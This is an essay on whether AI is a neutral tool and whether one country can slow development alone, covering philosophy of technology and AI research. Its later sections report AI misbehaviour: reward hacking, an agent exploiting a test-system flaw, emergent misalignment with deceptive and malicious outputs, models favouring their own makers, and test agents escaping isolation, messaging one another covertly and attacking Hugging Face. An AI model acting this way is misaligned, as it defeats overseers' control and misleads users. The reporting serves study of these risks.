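# Is AI a neutral tool, and does competition between states make slowing down alone futile?

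## What is claimed when people say AI is neutral, spreads anyway and cannot be slowed by one country?

A common argument against slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI), known as the race argument, is that a country that slows down alone gives up its lead to its rivals and becomes no safer. The argument now mostly concerns the United States, whose companies build the most capable AI systems, and China, whose best systems are some months behind. People often combine it with two older ideas about technology in general. The first, the neutrality thesis, is that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and only its uses deserve praise or blame. The second is that no single government can prevent diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others.

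The argument became central to American politics in September 2026. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing had got around their internet restrictions and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, cited the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. President Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day, citing China.

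### The argument and the people who make it

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is a neutral tool, so what matters is who holds it.
2. AI will spread whatever one country does.
3. Rival countries will not slow down.
4. Therefore a country that slows alone loses its lead and buys no safety.

Hardly anyone states all four together. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave an early version of the neutrality premise in June 2023 while promoting his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him as saying that AI is "owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". If that is right, the important question is which people, and Andreessen ended his essay on that question. He wanted Western AI to dominate China's,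 and Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023) quotes him: "We win, they lose." Trump's remarks of September 2026 also emphasize who is in charge. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes a post in which he wrote that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

Amodei, who wants to slow down, recently made a version of the claim that AI spreads regardless. He wrote in September 2026 that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had described how this could happen in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that China's route to parity was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". But his claim is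 weaker than the premise that AI spreads regardless. He thought theft would succeed because American laboratories guarded their secrets badly, and he urged them to tighten security. A government could at least partly correct that failure.

Aschenbrenner is also a source for the premise about rivals. He argued that the United States should plan for a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do intellectual work at or above the human level). This was a planning assumption, and he conceded that Beijing might prove incompetent or stifle its own industry with regulation. In July 2026, Hajdari (2026) reported in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that Beijing "has so far shown no sign of wanting to" slow down. But that is evidence of what China does while the United States is racing, and much weaker evidence of what it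 would do if the United States stopped.

Of these claims, the conclusion that one country cannot slow AI has the most speakers. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump told reporters on 13 September 2026. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who put the American lead at six to nine months and inferred that "every month counts". On 15 September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its competitive edge, according to a Reuters report that Qi (2026) relayed for Chinese readers in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

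The claim that a slowdown gives up the lead and the claim that it brings no safety need different support. A slowdown loses the lead outright only if it lasts longer than the lead and the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. Whether it improves safety depends largely on whether AI is neutral. If the danger comes only from bad owners, a lead in good hands is itself the safety measure, and giving up any of it is simply a loss. But part of the danger may be loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. In that case, a country can win the race and still be harmed by what it has built, so the months it spends on safety beforehand have some value. A defender of the argument can reply that a less careful rival would build the uncontrollable system anyway. This is a serious reply, but it relies entirely on diffusion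 and rivalry and no longer on the claim that AI is neutral.

So one of these premises can be true while another is false. AI could be far from neutral and still spread within months. It could spread slowly, because chips are scarce and companies keep their secrets, while rival governments race to develop it. Or it could be neutral and spread fast among governments that have agreed to develop it slowly.

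Amodei and Aschenbrenner each accept some parts of this argument and reject others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". He says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and how well they can look inside it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only the user matters. Yet he also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects extreme safety risks once AI systems begin to improve AI. He wants the democracies to have a lead of about two years so that they can "cash in" some of it, for example by waiting six months at a critical moment. He thinks a lead of only two months would leave them no margin. He therefore wants them to get well ahead first and slow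 down later.

Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, spoke to people in Washington who favoured widening the US lead before slowing down. None of them had a clear answer when asked how far ahead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent objection to any limit on speed, because the lead that would satisfy people depends as much on how threatened they feel as on any measurement.

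An official who calls for "technology-neutral" AI rules takes no position on whether AI is neutral. Lawyers use the phrase for rules that favour no particular technology. A limit on a car's emissions in grams per kilometre is technology-neutral, because the manufacturer may meet it with any engine, but an order to fit a certain filter is not. The European Union's data protection law of 2016 follows the same principle by protecting personal data whatever technique a company uses to process it. A legislator who thinks AI is dangerous in itself can write a technology-neutral law about it, and someone who thinks AI is a mere tool can support a ban on exporting one kind of chip.

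### What a country would be slowing

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, a computer runs the model on a great many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the outputs. In the first stage, pretraining, the model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data. In post-training, the developer refines it for particular work, such as writing software or answering questions safely.

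Developers have shifted compute from pretraining to post-training. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining took 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take about 7 per cent by late 2026, while post-training rose from about 5 to 55 per cent. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore leave most compute unrestricted, although later stages still build on the pretrained model.

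Compute means processing power, mostly from specialised chips, which developers need both to train models and to run them. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. This is one reason a laboratory that gave up a large share of its compute would fall back by less than the size of the cut suggests.

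A model's weights are a computer file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without its developer, which is why companies fear theft of the weights more than most other leaks. In an open-weight release, the developer lets anyone download, run and modify the model, and cannot recall the copies. Many Chinese companies release their best models this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to theirs and keep the weights. Hajdari compares open models to a published recipe and closed ones to a restaurant dish. The comparison slightly overstates how much open-weight models disclose, since the weights alone do not reveal the data and methods used to make them.

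A competitor can learn from a closed model too. In distillation, a developer gives a stronger model large numbers of questions or tasks and trains its own model on the answers. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. The term covers distillation as well as what a close follower gains from published ideas, cheaper training data and stolen secrets. A developer that drafts advances faster than it could alone, and how much faster depends partly on the developer it follows.

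### Four meanings of "slowing"

The most drastic way to slow AI is a halt, in which developers stop training more capable models. In most proposals, people could still use existing models. A halt can also be partial, covering only some kinds of AI. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, called in September 2026 for a full pause on self-improving AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

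Pacing slows development so that safety work can keep up. Governments or companies might cap the compute used for new models, or restrict the use of AI to automate AI research. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he expects progress would still feel fast.

In a release delay, a company withholds a finished model from the public for longer, usually to test it. Its internal work continues, so capabilities inside the company need not grow more slowly. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* reports Amodei's account that Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead over its competitors.

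Ordinary safety rules, such as requirements for risk assessments, audits, incident reports and outside testing, place obligations on developers without dictating how fast they develop AI. Complying takes time and money, but perhaps not much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the rules' effect on the race is so small that "even the sign is uncertain". Trump also left room for such rules. Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* reported that he said "We can put guardrails" in the same remarks in which he refused to slow down.

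Rules and slowdowns overlap. In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for mandatory tests, and a regulator that can block the release of models that fail them can delay releases. He also proposes, in a passage quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, blocking the training of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. This would limit the pace of development by law, and it would amount to a halt for a company that cannot meet the standard.

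Anthropic's slowdown shows how much the details matter. The company postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls this substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between a ninth and a quarter of such a lead. The lead actually lost should be smaller, because smaller research projects continued in the meantime, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes. Outsiders cannot measure the loss. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when the pause ends.

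### Alone, on condition, or by agreement

A country can adopt any of these measures unilaterally, conditionally or by agreement. The race argument concerns unilateral slowdowns, which a country undertakes without any agreement that others do the same. Under conditional restraint, a country offers to hold back if others do. Agreed restraint rests on a treaty or similar bargain, normally with some means of checking that each side complies.

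A slowdown by one company is different from a slowdown by one country. If Anthropic slows alone, OpenAI and Google can carry on, and the American lead over China may not change. This explains how Sacks could believe that every month counts and still tell worried companies in September to slow down if they wished and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If all the leading American companies took that advice at once, the result would be much like a unilateral slowdown by the United States.

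Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, but Tech Trenches dismissed this as a promise the company would never have to keep, since at least one rival was sure to refuse. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), the agreements Amodei has in mind range from a ban on certain dangerous uses, through shared testing and a global standards body, to a limit on how fast AI may improve AI. He thinks a broad cap on the pace of development would be much harder to agree on, because the reward for breaking it could be enormous.

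Much of the public dispute comes from people answering one kind of proposal as if it were another. Johnson warned against a moratorium three days after Amodei had published an essay that expressly did not ask for one. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirizes this habit in a dialogue where a supporter keeps proposing a treaty with China and the opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause alone. The piece also includes real quotations. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international pause under a treaty that China signs too. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to stop that no country suffers for joining in. The race argument described above doesn't address either proposal, because its conclusion is only about one country slowing alone. An opponent would have to show that China would refuse such a deal or cheat on it.

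The supporter in the dialogue says that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause," which seems right for a complete halt but not for milder measures. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate its own laboratories without waiting for an agreement with China and still keep its lead. Anyone who holds that view has to answer the race argument directly.

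## Is any technology morally neutral?

The claim that AI is a neutral tool usually rests on the belief that all tools are neutral. People rarely argue for this belief because it seems obvious to them. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, gives examples of people expressing it. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a torture victim's skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry wrote that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. Most philosophers of technology nevertheless reject the neutrality thesis, and very few have defended it at length.

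### Pitt's defence

Joseph Pitt is the main exception. In *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014), he defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act. Only agents endorse anything, so on this definition values belong to people, and a tool can at most serve them. In an example from Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), the same knife can peel an orange for a starving person or kill an innocent one.

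Pitt also argues that if an object contained a value in any interesting sense, people could find it by examining the object. Suppose someone claims that the drawing of a road bridge contains the designer's prejudice. The drawing gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt asks how anyone could tell that the height is a human value and the depth is not. He doesn't find the values in the finished bridge either. He asks, "How much do they weigh?" and says that he sees bricks, stones and pavement.

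The same object can also mean different things to different people. The president of Virginia Tech may see the university's football stadium as a symbol of prestige, while the players see a step towards a professional career and the students see everything they like about the place. Pitt finds no reason to say the stadium contains one of these values and not the others.

Pitt accepts that engineers make moral choices. Someone who picks a cheaper way of casting a concrete ceiling has decided how much risk to tolerate. But people weigh values in all their decisions, so if this is all that critics of neutrality mean, their claim is trivial. He also suspects them of giving people an excuse for their choices. Machines don't make anyone do anything, he says, and a person who shoots someone has chosen to.

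He holds that artefacts *cannot* embody values, and Heyndels points out that a single clear exception, even an imaginary one, would refute this. Such an exception would not show that all technologies embody values, and a critic can agree that hammers are neutral. The race argument requires only that AI be neutral. Its defenders could be wrong about technology in general and still be right about AI, though they could no longer infer AI's neutrality from the nature of tools.

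### Bridges and power stations

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) is the best-known attack on the thesis. Winner argued that machines and structures can "embody specific forms of power and authority", and described two ways this happens. Sometimes the design of a particular thing settles a dispute within a community. In other cases, a whole kind of technology seems to require, or at least to suit very well, a particular kind of political relationship.

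Winner's famous example of a design that settles a dispute was a set of bridges over the parkways of Long Island. He wrote that the planner Robert Moses built them too low for buses in order to keep black people who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Winner took his evidence from Robert Caro's biography of Moses. In 1999 Bernward Joerges disputed that evidence, and Woolgar and Cooper published a paper whose title counts the bridges among the field's "urban legends".

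Miller takes no side on the history and treats the story as true for the sake of argument. Heyndels says that a philosopher needs only a possible case. That is correct, but it also makes the bridges a less useful example than they seem, because even if the whole story were true, Pitt would answer that the racism was Moses's and the bridge was merely low. Historians can establish whether Moses used bridges to exclude people, but not whether the exclusion is a property of the bridges. The story is also only about a few particular bridges, since slightly higher ones would have let the buses through.

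Nuclear power belongs to Winner's other category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* summarizes his view that nuclear energy and railways seem to require a certain authoritative management structure. Nuclear power is harder for Pitt to answer because it involves neither a prejudiced designer nor a malicious user. Anyone who runs a reactor has to control it strictly, whatever they want the electricity for.

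The claim is plausible for a power station but much less so for a country. Democracies and dictatorships both run nuclear reactors, although according to the abstract of Winner's essay, some people at the time even said that nuclear power leads to an authoritative system and solar energy to freedom and social equity. Winner's weaker wording, "strongly compatible with", fits this evidence better than "require".

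### Does a sea dike contain safety?

In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) locate an artefact's value in its designed function. They hold that an artefact embodies a value if its designers made it for the sake of that value and the properties they gave it can promote that value. A sea dike meets both conditions because engineers build it to protect people from floods, and protection from floods is hardly distinct from safety. A natural sandbank might keep out the same water, but it would embody no value because nobody designed it. A knife differs from the dike because its function is to cut, and whether cutting does any good depends on what someone cuts.

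They don't claim that a dike would keep its value in a world without people. Miller gives the example of a gun floating in outer space, which is neutral because nobody is there for it to harm or protect. The disagreement is about whether, once people are around, the value lies partly in the artefact or only in what they do with it.

Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, argues that relying on the designer's intention causes its own problems. Outsiders often can't tell what a designer intended, and the intention stays fixed even if everyone later uses the thing for something else. By most accounts Alfred Nobel did not mean dynamite for killing people, but people have used it that way ever since. Heyndels therefore counts users' purposes as well as designers', so an invention's value can change if most people come to use it for something better or worse. This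 solves the problem but brings Heyndels closer to Pitt, who had said all along that we should judge the uses. The hardest cases for Pitt are those in which people use a thing as its designer intended. Heyndels's list includes dikes, city benches with spikes that stop homeless people from sleeping on them, and the Nazi gas chambers.

### How to find a value in an object

Miller takes up Pitt's demand to be shown the value, and proposes a test. An artefact embodies a value if:

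- its function is value-laden;
- it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively; and
- those features have no other reasonable justification.

The furnaces of the Nazi death camps seem to pass this test. Miller draws on a study by the philosopher Eric Katz, who found that they had extra chambers to speed up cremation, no ornament, and no means of keeping one person's ashes apart from another's. The builder of an ordinary crematorium would have had no reason to design them this way.

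The test also suggests reading Pitt's drawing by asking why each number is what it is. The weight of the traffic may fully explain the depth of the roadbed. If nothing explains an unusually low bridge except that it stops buses, then the height, unlike the depth, is evidence of a purpose. This can be hard to show in practice, since a low bridge might simply have been cheaper. The test is only a sufficient condition, so a technology can fail it without being neutral. A technology with many purposes will usually fail, because almost any feature has several justifications.

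Heyndels accepts Miller's conclusion but not most of his reasons. Miller had argued, for instance, that one can read the value of safety off a danger sign. Heyndels thinks Pitt can easily reply that the message doesn't affect the metal and exists only because people interpret it. He thinks Pitt goes wrong earlier, by describing a bridge as bricks and stones. A description of its weight, shape and position leaves out values, but it also leaves out that it is a bridge. Such a description also can't express that a hammer is broken, because "broken" means that the hammer no longer does what it is for. To describe an artefact as an artefact, one has to mention its function and the intentions behind it.

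Researchers can also study functions by ordinary methods. Historians study documents to find out why someone built a thing, as in the dispute over Moses's bridges. Anthropologists can discover functions that nobody intended. Totem poles may strengthen a tribe's sense of identity, which may help explain why the tribe keeps making them, even if no member has ever noticed this effect.

The step from function to moral value is easier to contest. Heyndels reasons that people can approve or disapprove of intentions, so anyone who discovers the intention behind a spiked bench has found a moral value in the bench. Pitt could agree that the bench has a function and that choosing that function was cruel, but still attribute the cruelty to the city council. Heyndels himself writes that the values in artefacts derive from what people do or culpably overlook, and that people should be held responsible.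 The two sides can therefore agree on every fact about the bench and disagree only about whether "embodies a value" describes those facts well. But to agree on those facts, Pitt has to give up the idea that the bench is mere matter that gets a purpose only when somebody sits on it.

Miller gives a good answer to Pitt's charge of triviality, which is that decisions people build into things can be unusually hard to reverse. A council can repeal an unjust rule with a vote, but a choice engineers have made in steel and concrete may outlast everyone who agreed with it. The New York subway, for example, has many staircases and few lifts. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people from the start, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it and moving water mains and power lines.

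Miller adds that the complaint about excuses applies to the neutrality view too. Arms dealers say that they merely supply neutral tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, claimed at Nuremberg that he had dealt only with technical matters. He later wrote that he had exploited the blind devotion of technicians, who had no scruples because technology seemed neutral. Since people can misuse either view to avoid blame, that risk is a poor reason to accept or reject either one.

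Harms that nobody intended are harder to judge. In 2009 users complained that an HP camera followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. Heyndels says such a device goes against fairness, whatever its makers intended, because it contributes to a larger system of inequality. But everything contributes to many systems. By Heyndels's own account, a water bottle on a desk contributes to the global economy. To condemn a technology on these grounds, one has to show how much it contributes and to what, which is a question about its effects.

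### Opposed values of unequal strength

In *On Good and Evil* (2023), an essay for the OEB conference, Luciano Floridi calls technologies "double-charged", meaning that each carries some potential for good and some for evil, usually in unequal amounts. He rejects both Pitt's thesis and the weaker one that technologies carry values but the good and bad ones cancel out. A ball may lie still because nothing is pushing it, or because two equal forces are pushing it from opposite sides. Floridi thinks every technology is like the second ball, which will start rolling if either force increases slightly.

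A coffee maker can burn someone's fingers, but it strongly favours good uses because its designers meant it to make coffee. Even knives, the usual example of a neutral tool, favour different uses depending on their design. A bayonet is suited to killing, and a child's blunt butter knife to spreading butter. Floridi therefore objects to the common view that governments should regulate only how people use AI, not its design and development. He gives modest examples of design that makes good outcomes more likely, such as microwave ovens that stop when someone opens the door.

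The comparison makes the matter look more exact than it is. Physicists can measure two forces in the same unit and subtract one from the other, but nobody has a unit for the good and evil in a bayonet. Heyndels doubts that such a "calculus of values" makes sense. Floridi judges that digital technologies, including AI, have a much stronger force for good than for evil "when properly designed". Readers worried about AI will want to know how often that condition holds.

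### What an invention makes cheaper

We can say a lot about how technology influences people without claiming that objects contain values. *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things* (Morrow, 2013) starts from the economists' assumption that people do more of something when they have to give up less for it, compared with the alternatives. What they give up can be anything, including time and effort. A woman who lives three hours from New York needs nine hours to see a three-hour Broadway show, and may prefer her local theatre. If a fast train cuts the journey to one hour, she needs only five, and she may start going to Broadway even though her tastes haven't changed and nobody has forced her.

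Morrow uses this idea against a version of the neutrality thesis that is harder to refute than Pitt's. According to this version, an invention can make the world worse on balance only if its users want something immoral or act out of ignorance. Even the gas chambers might count as neutral in this sense, since nobody would have built them without vicious aims. Morrow's counterexample is the fishing industry, where decent and well-informed people do harm because of an invention.

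In an invented example, a hundred boats share a fishery, and the stock recovers each year as long as the total catch stays below 600 tonnes. With the old nets, each boat can catch at most 5 tonnes, so the fleet never takes more than 500 and no crew has to think about limits. Then new gear lets each boat catch 10 tonnes. If every crew uses it fully, the fleet takes 1,000 tonnes and the stock shrinks. The crews would all be better off in the long run if they stopped at 5. But if one crew stops at 5 while the other ninety-nine take 10, the total only falls to 995, so that crew gives up half its catch and the stock shrinks anyway. Each crew therefore keeps taking 10, and after some years they may all catch less than they did with the old nets.

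This is a collective action problem, in which each member of a group has reason to do something that leaves the whole group worse off when everyone does it. Morrow thinks nuclear weapons created another. Any country could become a great power by building them if no one else had them, but when all the great powers built them, the chance of collective annihilation rose.

A defender of neutrality can reply that the crews are selfish, and that selfishness is a vice. Morrow answers that morality doesn't demand constant sacrifice, especially when one person's sacrifice is almost useless. He adds that a trait shared by nearly everyone is part of the background against which technologies operate, so blaming it is like blaming the harm from a toxic insecticide on people's susceptibility to it. The point about useless sacrifice seems right in the fishing case. But even if every crew is guilty, the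 new gear still explains what changed, because the crews were just as selfish when they had the old nets, and the fish survived.

Most of the replies to the other objections do not refute this more modest claim, that technologies change what people do by making actions easier or harder. The claim does not depend on values in objects or on hidden intentions, and it is compatible with blaming only people. At least one defender of neutrality accepts something close to it. *All Technology is Value-neutral* argues that only persons hold values, and in the same passage says that technologies "either advance or undermine human values".

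Morrow assumes that people's preferences stay the same. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek makes the bolder claim that a technology can change how people see a situation and themselves, so that a gun makes its holder a potential gunman. Testimony from people who have carried guns is mixed. Miller, who carried a rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, says it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with the experience of Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and carried a gun as a teenager. Canada wrote that it was like becoming a superhero, and that he knew he would sooner or later pull the trigger. If both are right, a gun's effect depends on who is carrying it and where.

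Even if an invention tends to cause harm, it does not follow that anyone should restrict it. Morrow says that showing the neutrality thesis is false does not settle that question. Inventors can rarely foresee distant effects, and penalizing them for how society uses their work could stop useful inventions as well as harmful ones.

### Three senses of "neutral"

Much of this dispute comes from using "neutral" for different claims. Someone who calls a technology neutral may mean that it has **no moral status**, that is, that it cannot deserve blame or be wronged. This is true of hammers, dikes and reactors, and Pitt's critics need not deny it. Heyndels only leaves open the possibility that people will one day create something that belongs to the moral community.

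People who call technology neutral may instead mean that it has **no built-in purpose**. This isn't true of all technology, since dikes and spiked benches were made to do particular jobs. It is closer to true of tools with a broad function. A knife also has a purpose, but cutting is neither moral nor immoral in itself.

Or they may mean that it has **no tendency in its effects**, so that introducing it makes neither good nor bad outcomes more likely. This is the hardest of the three to defend. People adopt an invention because it makes something easier, and then they do more of that thing. The good and bad effects could still balance, but anyone who claims this needs evidence about that technology and the society that will use it.

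The claim about moral status is the easiest to defend, but people often use it to support conclusions that require the claim about tendency. Nobody can blame a fishing net, but it doesn't follow that all that matters is who owns it. The crews in Morrow's example could all have been decent people, and giving their gear to a hundred equally decent crews would not have saved the fish.

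## Is an AI system a neutral tool?

"AI" can mean a training method, the weights that training produces, an assistant that a company sells, or an agent that carries out tasks through other software with little supervision. The claim that AI is neutral is most plausible for the training method. It is less plausible for weights and assistants, because people other than the user have already decided much of how they behave. It is least plausible for agents, because they can do things that nobody chose.

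### The training method

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) note in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that developers have used this method to beat humans at chess and Go and to cool Google's data centres more efficiently. Like a knife, the method has no built-in purpose that anyone could praise or blame.

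An AI system does have tendencies, however, because training strengthens whatever the program did before it earned a high reward, even if the designers wanted something else. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known example from about ten years ago, in which a program learning a boat-racing game collected the same targets again and again instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen when the score differs even slightly from what the designer wants, without any malice on the designer's part.

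### Dispositions in the weights

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a model can be disposed to cheat at hard tasks even if its user only gives it easy ones. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, but they often find out only after training what dispositions these produced.

During one training run, OpenAI told an agent to recreate a software package. The agent found a security flaw in the testing system, used it to reach the original package, submitted a copy, and received a high reward. Training reinforced attempts to find hidden files and probe the system's limits, and these attempts became more common as the run went on.

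Dispositions can also spread from one kind of task to others. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. This did not happen when the training examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security.

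In a later paper in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with "jailbroken" models, which developers have trained to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken models did what malicious users asked but did not show the same broad misbehaviour. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, yet they misbehaved across many subjects. A jailbroken model is therefore dangerous mainly when someone misuses it, which is how the neutrality thesis describes all tools, but a model trained on insecure code could harm a user who asked for nothing wrong.

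Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer part of an explanation. They had to add a special penalty during training to make a model misbehave only in the narrow task. General misbehaviour fitted the training examples better and was more stable when the researchers disturbed the model. The training method therefore favours some dispositions over others, whatever the developer prefers.

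They also isolated a pattern inside the model that corresponds to general misbehaviour, and suggest that developers could monitor it. This is probably the closest anyone has come to meeting Pitt's demand that critics find the value by examining the object. Pitt could still answer that they found a cause of bad outputs and not a value, because the model endorses nothing, though a user who gets malicious advice has the same problem either way.

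### An assistant with its maker's rules

Companies train a model to follow rules of conduct before selling it as an assistant, and some publish those rules. OpenAI's Model Spec says that the assistant must never steer users to pursue its own agenda. Anthropic's constitution asks its model, Claude, to be even-handed on political topics. These are values in the ordinary sense, and the companies deliberately put them in the model.

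In a 2025 disclosure, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described its efforts to limit the effect of biases "on the model's values", even though it wrote in the same document that "the technology itself is neutral" and that risks come from how people apply it. A company would have no reason to make these efforts if its model's behaviour depended only on the user.

Swoboda and Lauwaert use Pitt's own definition of a value to argue against him. If values are endorsements that motivate people to act, they argue, then people use them to rank their options when making decisions. An honest person who can't afford a book ranks leaving it on the shelf above stealing it. They accept that Pitt may be right about bridges, which don't rank anything. But an artificial agent does rank its options and act on the ranking, and if its designers have built it to rank them by honesty, they have given it that value.

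They require a model of morality inside the system that reliably guides its choices, so good behavior alone is not enough. A cash machine displays the correct balance, for example, but it only follows an instruction and contains no representation of honesty. They do not require consciousness, and they concede that such agents are not moral agents in the full human sense.

Their evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games in which a player reads about a situation and chooses what to do. Pan and colleagues, who created it in 2023, labelled the choices for 13 kinds of wrongdoing, including killing, stealing and deception. They first used reinforcement learning to train agents to collect as many achievements as possible. If a game rewards the player for eliminating a villain, such an agent will tend to shoot him. They then added an "artificial conscience", a language model that rates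 how immoral each option is. A worse rating lowers the agent's estimate of the reward for that option, which makes the agent less likely to choose it.

The agent with the conscience behaved better in ten categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the conscience's training data may not have clearly marked white lies as wrong, but they had no access to the data. Pan and colleagues also tested agents based on GPT-4. When they told one to behave morally, it improved in every category except deception, where it was slightly worse. The best-behaved agent of all had also been told not to care about achievements.

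The experiment with the conscience supports the argument against neutrality better than the one with instructions. One user can type a moral instruction and another can type the opposite, so a defender of neutrality could cite the GPT-4 results as proof that the user controls how the system behaves. The conscience, however, is part of the system before anyone uses it. The agent without a conscience is also less neutral than Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest when they call it "value-free". It ranked killing above mercy whenever killing earned more, because the people who set the rewards had counted only achievements.

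These experiments are old for this field, and the researchers knew which values they were adding. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) looked for a tendency that the companies had not announced. They collected 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. They used 25 prompts, which asked, for example, whether a story was correct or what it implied about the company's chief executive. Other models graded how favourable the answers were, without being told which company's model had written them.

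Finke and Casper estimated how much more favourable each company's models were when a story was about that company, after correcting for how favourable each model was in general and how bad each story was. A score of 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the model's own maker and entirely unfavourable ones about every other company, which no usable model would give. The scores were about 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. These four scores are very unlikely to be due to chance. The scores for Alibaba, Meta and Google were close to zero.

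One user showed a DeepSeek model an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no, pointing out that the accusation came from a competitor and that OpenAI was itself facing lawsuits over copyrighted data. That answer is reasonable on its own, and a reader would have to compare a great many answers to detect the bias.

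Finke and Casper do not know why the bias exists. A company may have trained its models to protect its reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by training them on its employees' writing. They also consider that a model might have developed the bias by itself, to preserve or promote itself, but nothing in their data favours this more alarming explanation. The effects are mostly small, and at all four companies the newest model was the least biased. That could be real progress or coincidence, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

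Whatever the cause, the user did not choose the bias. This contradicts Andreessen's picture of AI as something people own, use and control, since the maker's interests affect what the user gets. It does not undermine the race argument, because anyone who worries about Chinese models could cite DeepSeek's score as a reason to care who builds AI. But they would have to explain why the most biased models came from xAI, an American company.

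### Agents that nobody told to attack

In a 2017 post for the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, the philosopher John Danaher described the clearest way a technology could fail to be neutral, which is by developing preferences of its own and acting on them. For most of history, he wrote, humans had to conceive, make and use every technology, so there was always someone to share the praise or blame. That would change if technology acquired this kind of agency, and he thought in 2017 that it was "almost there, but not quite".

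The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good case for judging how much has changed. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to retrieve hidden data by using a particular security flaw in a program, and the instructions said to use only that flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on an isolated virtual computer.

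Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to take part in the attack.

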